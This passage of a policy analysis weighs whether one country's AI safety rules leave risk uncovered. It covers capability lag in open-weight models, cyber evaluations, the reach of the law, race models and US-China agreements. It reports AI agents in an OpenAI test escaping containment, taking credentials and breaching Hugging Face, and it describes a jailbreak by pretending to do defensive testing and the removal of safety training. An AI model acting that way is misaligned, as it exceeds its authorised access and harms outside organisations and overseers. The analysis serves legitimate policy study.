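Epoch AI's scores up to late May 2026 fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and the best Chinese model in the comparison, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. The lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the typical leader held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A US rule that named one company would therefore soon miss the leader, but a rule for all American developers would have covered every model that set a record.

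This measure includes only models that outsiders can test, so it misses any stronger ones that companies use only internally.

A US rule's complete coverage of the frontier is also temporary, because other developers later reach the same level. For open-weight models, Epoch estimated that this delay, called the capability lag, averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026.

Epoch calculated this for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

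That is a generous test. If Epoch had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, for example, it scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had five months earlier.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even the longer estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag had grown slightly. Epoch had not revised the four-month figure by late November, so it predates Kimi K3 and everything the American companies released in the autumn.

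The four-month lag and the seven-month Chinese lag are compatible because the seven months are an average since 2023, and early in that period the leading open-weight models came from Mistral and Meta. Chinese open models overtook American ones only in late 2024, according to the two public rankings that Lambert and Brand used.

General scores may hide differences between abilities, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyberattacks separately. The best open-weight model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

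AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. Together, the two results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

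Newer evidence points to the longer end of that range. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3 using known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

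This is consistent with a warning AISI gave in July. AISI had compared open models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI could not predict whether open models would repeat them as quickly.

Because of the lag, how much a rule covers depends on the date as well as the country. On AISI's short cyber tasks, only American closed models had reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6 when it came out in February 2026, so a US rule could have covered every model at that level. By June anyone could download a Chinese model that matched it, and the same rule would have covered only some of the models at that level.

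### The measures side by side

The table applies the formula to each measure, on the assumption that a rule covers everything from the country that makes it and nothing from anywhere else. Most entries are therefore upper limits. Differences of one point are due to rounding.

| Measure | US-only rule | China-only rule | Joint rule | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record-setting models since 2023 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Epoch AI |
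| Research papers using one model family, open or closed, January–June 2026 | 66% or more | 27% | 92% or more | Dunivin |
| Open-weight choices in those papers | 25% or more | 61% | 86% or more | Dunivin |
| All Hugging Face downloads, February 2025–February 2026 | 37% | 41% | 78% | Hugging Face; daily.dev |
| Downloads of open language models, to March 2026 | 35% | 56% | 92% | Lambert and Brand |
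| Downloads of the ten most popular open models above 250 billion parameters, to May 2026 | 21% | 79% | 100% | Lambert and Brand |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | At most 27% | 73% | 73–100% | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivative models, February 2026 | 26% | 70% | 96% | Lambert and Brand |

The most relevant row depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent. For the risk that the world's most capable system escapes its developer's control, the first row is the closest match, and including China in a US rule would add very little as long as American companies stay ahead. For the risk that a criminal removes the safeguards from a powerful model and runs it privately, the row on large open models is more relevant, and including China would raise the ceiling from 21% to 100%. For the risk that a hidden flaw spreads from one base model into thousands of products, the derivative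 row is the best available guide.

The table probably understates how much American rules would cover, because five of its eight rows leave out closed models entirely and another counts only downloads. In Dunivin's papers, the American share was about 25% among open-weight choices and at least 66% once closed models were included. The share of ordinary users who rely on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini might well be higher, but the companies' usage figures are not comparable with download counts.

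The formula also ignores leakage, which could make a US rule's real coverage of misuse lower than the figure in the table. How much lower depends on how good the alternatives are, so the capability lag matters as much as the shares.

None of these measures weights models by the damage they could do, so a harmless model that a testing program downloads every night counts for more than a dangerous one that a criminal group downloads once.

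## The objection that one country's rules leave much of the risk uncovered

Critics of national AI safety rules argue that a rule in one country mostly moves dangerous activity to models made in another. Even supporters of regulation have accepted part of this argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed licensing or registration for the most capable models before the US Senate in 2023, but warned that it would need international coordination to work, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). By July 2026, critics were using the argument against measures already in force. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that White House restrictions on American developers might help their Chinese rivals.

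Applied to an American rule, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Soon after an American model gains a dangerous capability, a comparable foreign model has it too.
2. People who intend harm can switch to the foreign model.
3. The US government cannot control the foreign model.
4. An American rule therefore prevents little harm, while American developers pay for it.

The second premise is a claim about leakage. The other two would matter much less without it, because a foreign model does not undermine an American rule if attackers can't or won't use that model.

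### How comparable the foreign models are

A capability lag of about four months supports the first premise, but it is an average over many kinds of task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 that shows how much the gap can vary. The testers gave the models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that outcome on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

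Kimi K3 came closer on the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven of ten. In July, then, criminals had no good open-weight substitute for the closed models if they wanted to take over browsers, and a mediocre one if they wanted to break into a weakly defended company.

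In practice, the gap for attackers is probably smaller than these results suggest, because the testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer has to get past those safeguards, whereas someone with Kimi K3's weights can train its refusals away.

The first premise also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights and core technology of very large or highly ranked models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rules would cover a model if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*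 (2026) reports that the ministry cited the danger of non-state groups using such technology to attack critical infrastructure.

If Beijing refused many licences, the supply of substitutes would shrink without any agreement with Washington. The draft would let Beijing restrict open releases, but there is little sign so far that it wants to. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. It also doesn't cover access through application programming interfaces, the connections through which customers' software uses a hosted model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

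### Who can switch

Many businesses have already switched to Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report from two US House committees. In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

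These companies switched models for price and flexibility, not to escape safety rules. But their experience shows that a competent software team can switch without much trouble, and a competent criminal group presumably can too.

Cost would not stop such a group. Commey cites AISI's estimates that an attempted network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The estimates leave out staff and the work of finding a target. Running a large model privately is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, although smaller set-ups may work. An attacker without that equipment can rent access from a hosting company, but the company may notice what the attacker is doing.

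The best-documented AI cyberattack is some evidence against the second premise. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against roughly 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state, which could easily have run a Chinese open-weight model privately. The group instead used an American closed model, which gave Anthropic the chance to detect the campaign.

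The attackers probably chose the American agent because they thought it was better. Open models were then six to ten months behind on cyber tasks, so the same group might choose differently now. The case still shows that attackers don't automatically move to the model with the fewest controls, especially when the controlled one is more capable and they expect to fool it. This group persuaded the agent that it was doing defensive security testing.

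Leakage may also involve people who mean no harm. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. The institute wants American companies to publish more model weights, so it has a reason to stress the contrast. But if the tests are right, an American rule that pushed ordinary companies towards Chinese models could increase accidents.

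### What national and EU law can reach

The third premise is true of publication, since US law cannot stop a Chinese company from posting model weights. Controls on chip sales can only slow the training of later models. Commey explains that China's own 2023 rules on generative AI impose duties on content, data, privacy and incident handling on companies that serve the Chinese public, but that they exclude research and internal use and give China no power to recall weights from abroad.

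*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compares model weights with encryption software. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, largely because code is easy to copy. The comparison works for weights that are already public, but less well for the next frontier model, because only a few companies can afford to train one and governments know who they are.

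A government can also regulate the market in which a model is sold. The EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine gives Alibaba a reason to comply if it wants European customers, but it gives much less reason to a developer that earns nothing in Europe and posts its model's weights online.

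The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25, so the Act probably covers those models. SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, which no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed by 20 October 2026.

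Neither threshold covers derivative models well. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes can fall well below what counts as significant.

A state could also regulate companies that host Chinese open-weight models on its territory. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already offer tools that identify customers, trace their requests and restrict where a model runs, and a state could require similar controls from these hosts. For example, Airbnb says it runs the few Chinese models it uses through approved US-based providers, according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*. An American rule on hosting would cover that use.

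Liability law could add pressure. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that sells a service built on an open-weight model could have to pay for harm from a defect even if nobody proves negligence. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption would probably cover many uploads by individuals.

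Governments can also set rules for users. Global Times reports that the Department of Homeland Security told US civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. It also cites a Reuters report that officials have discussed making American companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Such rules change how agencies and listed companies behave, but they would not affect a gang running a downloaded model on its own machines.

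*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which draws on financial regulation, concedes that uneven rules create havens from regulation but argues that aligning the rules of the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would deter much of the avoidance. This is plausible for companies because, like banks, they need access to large markets. It is less convincing for open-weight models, since a single publisher outside the group can release a model for anyone to use.

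The third premise is therefore too broad. A state has considerable power over foreign models that companies sell, host or use openly on its territory, and most ordinary use is of this kind. But it has almost no power over private copies, which serious attackers can choose to use.

### The cost, and the same objection in reverse

An abrupt order to restrict access to a model burdens domestic developers far more than a scheduled safety test does. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, even inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Kitson says the halt lasted two weeks.

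A few weeks of testing would still use up part of a lead of only a few months. But a rival's model can be 30 times cheaper, so testing is unlikely to be the main reason customers leave. The objection is more convincing about the harm a one-country rule fails to prevent than about the business it drives away.

Beijing could make the same objection to rules of its own. If China alone required its developers to hold back models with dangerous cyber abilities, the rule would not affect the most capable models, because they are American. Attackers would have to get past the safeguards on those models, but the group that Anthropic detected in 2025 did so.

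A Chinese rule would do more to reduce the risk from downloadable weights. If the best Chinese weights were no longer available, an attacker would have to use something like Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is somewhat less capable. A China-only rule would therefore make misuse by private actors harder for a while, but it would do nothing about an accident inside OpenAI.

### A worked example over 24 months

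A simple calculation shows how much the lag matters. Suppose an American closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks reliably, and US law requires safeguards that completely prevent its misuse. The law protects hospitals until an unregulated model can do the same thing:

share of the period protected = months until an unregulated model matches ÷ 24

If a Chinese open-weight model matches the capability after four months, the American rule protects for 4 of the 24 months, or 17%. If both countries require the safeguard and the next developer outside them is 12 months behind, the joint rule protects for 12 of the 24 months, or 50%. The 12-month figure is invented for this example. If the real lag were six months, the joint rule would protect for 25% of the period.

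The result for the American rule also varies, and would be 29% at seven months, the highest of AISI's estimates for cyberattacks. A shorter period raises the result for either rule. Over 12 months, the same assumptions give 33% for one country and 100% for both.

The example leaves out two things that favour the one-country rule. Some attackers will take longer than four months to switch, and some never will. New capabilities also keep arriving, and each one starts a new period of protection. As long as American companies stay ahead, a US rule would always cover the newest and perhaps most dangerous capabilities, though each only briefly.

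The example also overstates how much both rules protect, because it assumes perfect safeguards. If a closed model's safeguards stopped only half of attempted misuse, both percentages would effectively halve. The joint rule would also provide 12 months of protection only if both governments enforced it.

### Whether restriction can backfire

A one-country rule might also do harm. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, users will switch to unapproved tools or to foreign providers with weaker rules, where nobody can monitor them. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies. A study Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of them offer the specialised chips that AI needs.

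Gomes supports this with evidence. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Researchers also removed the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own customisation service, using ten examples, for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent this if the developer lets customers retrain the model.

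The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm overall. Office workers who use a banned chatbot are a poor guide to how people planning an attack would behave, and chips are a different product from models. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain. He prefers building controls into the chips that run models.

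Commey tries to work out when restriction backfires. In his mathematical model, a laboratory has already built an AI model that people can use for both attack and defence, and a planner chooses one of four policies:

- keep the AI model behind controlled access
- give selected defenders early access, then publish the weights
- publish the weights at once with default safeguards
- publish them at once with few restrictions

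Sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders all respond to the policy. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a foreign model. Each group finds one after a random time that averages 1/λ years, where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. In Commey's illustrative starting case, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average wait is about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 for the defenders.

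The chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). After one year, this chance is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. Immediate publication would give both groups access, raising the attackers' chance of having access by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If the AI model were equally useful to both, publication would add more to defence than to sophisticated attack. Commey calls this asymmetric empowerment.

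That comparison does not settle which policy is best, because publication also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute. Commey therefore scores each policy by its total welfare:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit from people using the AI model, and H(t) is the expected harm at time t. Harm grows when attackers' capability outpaces defenders' and when opportunists misuse the model. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight. I is a one-time loss, mainly the expected loss from being unable to recall published weights.

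Commey's main result partly supports the objection. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less controlled access achieves. In a simplified version, publication can become the better policy if they find substitutes fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss is severe enough, controlled access remains better however quickly they find them.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. How often controlled access came out best depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on attackers' substitution rate. Its share rose from 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It fell from 25.3% in the quarter with the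 slowest substitution to 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest.

These percentages are shares of input combinations, not probabilities. Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the input ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

His results probably overstate what one country gains by restricting its own developers after foreign models catch up. His model has attackers and defenders finding substitutes independently, but the release of a model like Kimi K3 gives everyone the weights on the same day. He also assumes that, while the laboratory controls access, opportunistic misuse stays at 4% of what it would be after unrestricted publication. That figure would be too low once a comparable foreign model was available from a cheap hosting service.

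### Using the delay to repair defences

Four months can be valuable if defenders use them well. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic reported a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If a rule keeps such a model away from attackers while software companies fix those flaws, some of the protection lasts after a foreign model catches up.

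Commey gives the chance that defenders finish first as μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. The formula assumes the developer never publishes the weights. His starting case sets μ at 2.5 per year, so defenders take about 4.8 months on average. If attackers needed four months on average, λ would be 3, and defenders would finish first 45% of the time. If attackers needed the 12 months invented for the worked example, λ would be 1, and the chance would be 71%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured either rate and a model's release date is not the same as the date attackers put it to use.

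Even so, a 45% chance of repairing a serious flaw first is worth much more than the worked example's 17% suggests, because the example counts only the months before a substitute appears and leaves out anything defenders achieve during that time.

The United States has begun to organise this work through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026. It collects reports of flaws found with AI and sends them to the people who can fix them. The announcement included no figures on how many flaws had been repaired or how quickly. A company such as Google can update most copies of a browser within weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may take years to update its systems. A few months is also very little time to prepare for a new pathogen.

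Safeguards can also slow defenders down. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to use hosted frontier models to analyse the attack. Safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran themselves. A one-country rule meant to gain time would therefore need to give verified defenders a quick way past the safeguards.

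### Accidents and loss of control

The objection is strongest for deliberate misuse, especially by skilled groups that can run an open-weight model in private. It is weaker for accidents, because a government can regulate the businesses that use a foreign model. The government has less power over a hidden flaw in the model itself, but it can test the published weights and warn users.

The objection does not apply to loss of control over AI systems inside the leading laboratories. People who want to misuse AI can avoid one country's rules by switching to another country's models, but the danger of losing control arises where companies build and test the most capable systems, which for now is mainly in the United States.

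The Hugging Face incident is the clearest example so far. OpenAI was testing several of its models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation in August named an internal research model as the main driver and described agents working together and using the internet without authorisation. Other American companies, including Meta, reported in 2026 that their AI had broken into outside organisations' systems.

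Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue". In their view, the models did what they had been told to do, which was to find ways through a computer system, and the people running the test failed to contain them. Their warning against reading hostile intent into the incident is fair. Under either interpretation, OpenAI ran the test, and American law could have required stronger isolation, outside supervision or a prompt report, whatever China's rules said.

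To do this, the law would have to cover testing and internal use, because the main model in the incident was for internal research only.

This advantage of a US-only rule could shrink as Chinese developers catch up. Moonshot warned in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. A US law could not require Moonshot to contain its next model during testing, and neither government could supervise everyone who runs a downloaded copy as an agent.

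## The argument that a joint agreement is necessary

If a rule in one country leaves part of the risk uncovered, it is tempting to conclude that the United States and China need an agreement. People who argue this way may be making any of three claims:

- **An agreement is necessary to slow or limit frontier development.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).
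- **An agreement is necessary to contain misuse of open-weight models.** Few people say this outright. Bessent came close in May 2026, when he said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026).
- **An agreement would be useful but isn't necessary.** The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. It describes the benefit as "option value", meaning that the two governments could cooperate later if they needed to.

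### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing development here means slowing it enough for safety work to keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted tools, built with international coordination, that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter does not define how development would be slowed, which probably made it easier to sign but makes it harder to assess.

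On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was convinced by AI systems' growing role in building their successors and by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

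His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, in practice mainly China.

Amodei (2026) thinks an agreement with China is necessary for a global slowdown, but not for starting one in the United States. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* discussed principles for AI legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

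Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants to keep restrictions on advanced chips, protect models better against theft and stop unauthorised distillation. He has an interest in these measures because they would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. His call for outside evaluators and slower development would hurt Anthropic more, so it is somewhat more credible.

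The Washington think tank behind Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concentrated on loss of control. Its analysts argued before the September talks that safety research needs time more than it needs chips, energy or money. They proposed five results for the talks:

- a contact line for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development
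- a working group on how to slow it
- a declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a joint statement by the two presidents

Of the five, only the contact line had a clear counterpart in the September texts. Analysts at the Center for American Progress wanted both governments to have "real options available to them" if human control began to fail, but they did not expect a treaty or ask either government to accept a pause. Their position was more cautious than Amodei's.

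### The race argument

Those who think an agreement is necessary to slow frontier development usually rely on a race argument:

1. Each country gains from being ahead in AI.
2. Safety work costs time, which a rival can use to catch up or pull ahead.
3. Each country fears that the other will not pause.
4. Therefore neither country will restrain itself alone.

Trump and Anthropic both see an advantage in leading on AI, though they disagree about how much caution it needs. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News. Anthropic argued in a May policy paper that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

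In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies to Amodei that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. But he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

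AI companies have also promoted the idea of a race for their own benefit, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told Trump that America must win "the AI War". This is a good reason to discount what companies say about the race, but it doesn't show that there is no race, because governments may compete over a lead even if they exaggerate its value.

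The evidence that each side fears the other will not pause is clearer, at least in Washington. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Either country may still restrain itself to some degree without a joint agreement, even while racing the other. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after disclosing that their models had hacked other organisations, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. The US government also acted without waiting for China when it issued its June order against Anthropic and when it had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The race argument is more convincing for restraint that is long or expensive enough to make a country lose its lead.

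### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

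The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect these odds. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra ε chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when:

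ε × *se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

This safety level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own level alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's safety level, *s*, depends on what it knows about the other teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, setting *s* to its capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-placed team. With a larger lead, it can take more precautions and still win.

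The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, as it does throughout the table. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

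Surprisingly, the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. This result doesn't count against inspections of precautions, because the model doesn't cover a team that learns a rival is being careful and decides to be careful too. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The model gives some support to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust or merging projects, and could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. But the formula *s* = Δ/*e* also supports a different policy, increasing the American lead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's May paper envisaged a lead of 12 to 24 months and warned that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety standards.

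Chip restrictions might increase both the lead and the enmity. Suppose they raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 1. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, despite the larger lead. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect.

The model is also difficult to apply to two countries because the leading company and its closest rival are usually both American, and the lead changes hands often. A larger American lead over China would do little to relieve the competitive pressure between American companies. An agreement with China would also do little, unless the US government used it to bind those companies to the same rules.

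The model's percentages are not forecasts, because it covers a single race with one winner, while real companies release many AI models and can make money from second place. The model is more useful for showing that a team can choose to cut safety even when it knows that a disaster would be as bad for itself as for everyone else.

### Two games

Whether an agreement could stop such a race depends on what each country would do if it knew the other would hold back. Two simple games give different answers. The table shows the value of each outcome to one country, and the payoffs are the same for the other.

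| Game and choice | If the other country restrains itself | If the other country races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

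Confidence in the other side doesn't help. If *p* is the probability that the other country restrains itself, the expected values are:

restrain: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

race: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Racing is always worth one point more than not racing, so an agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than one point on any country that raced.

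In the assurance game, a country prefers to hold back if the other does, but it suffers badly if it holds back alone. The expected values are:

restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3, where *p* is a government's confidence that the other will show restraint. At 60% confidence, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. An agreement could therefore work here without any penalty if it made each government confident enough that the other would show restraint.

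The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. If a country that held back alone got 1 instead of 0, it would need only 50% confidence. A government could lower its own threshold, for instance, by strengthening its cyber defences so that a rival's lead would be less dangerous.

### Which game fits which risk

**Loss of control** looks like an assurance game if both governments believe an uncontrolled system would harm them both. Each would then gain less from winning a reckless race than from a safe draw. Bauschard similarly asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

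But leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. In September Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. A president who believes that has little reason to give up a lead, so for him the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence could change what leaders believe. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief China on the Hugging Face attack, and quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks openly showing what happened could influence Beijing.

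Its analysts also argue that China has its own reasons to act, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The analysts suspect that Beijing worries less about Chinese laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model under commercial pressure. This is plausible, but mostly inferred from the party's interests and from Xi's public remarks about keeping AI under human control.

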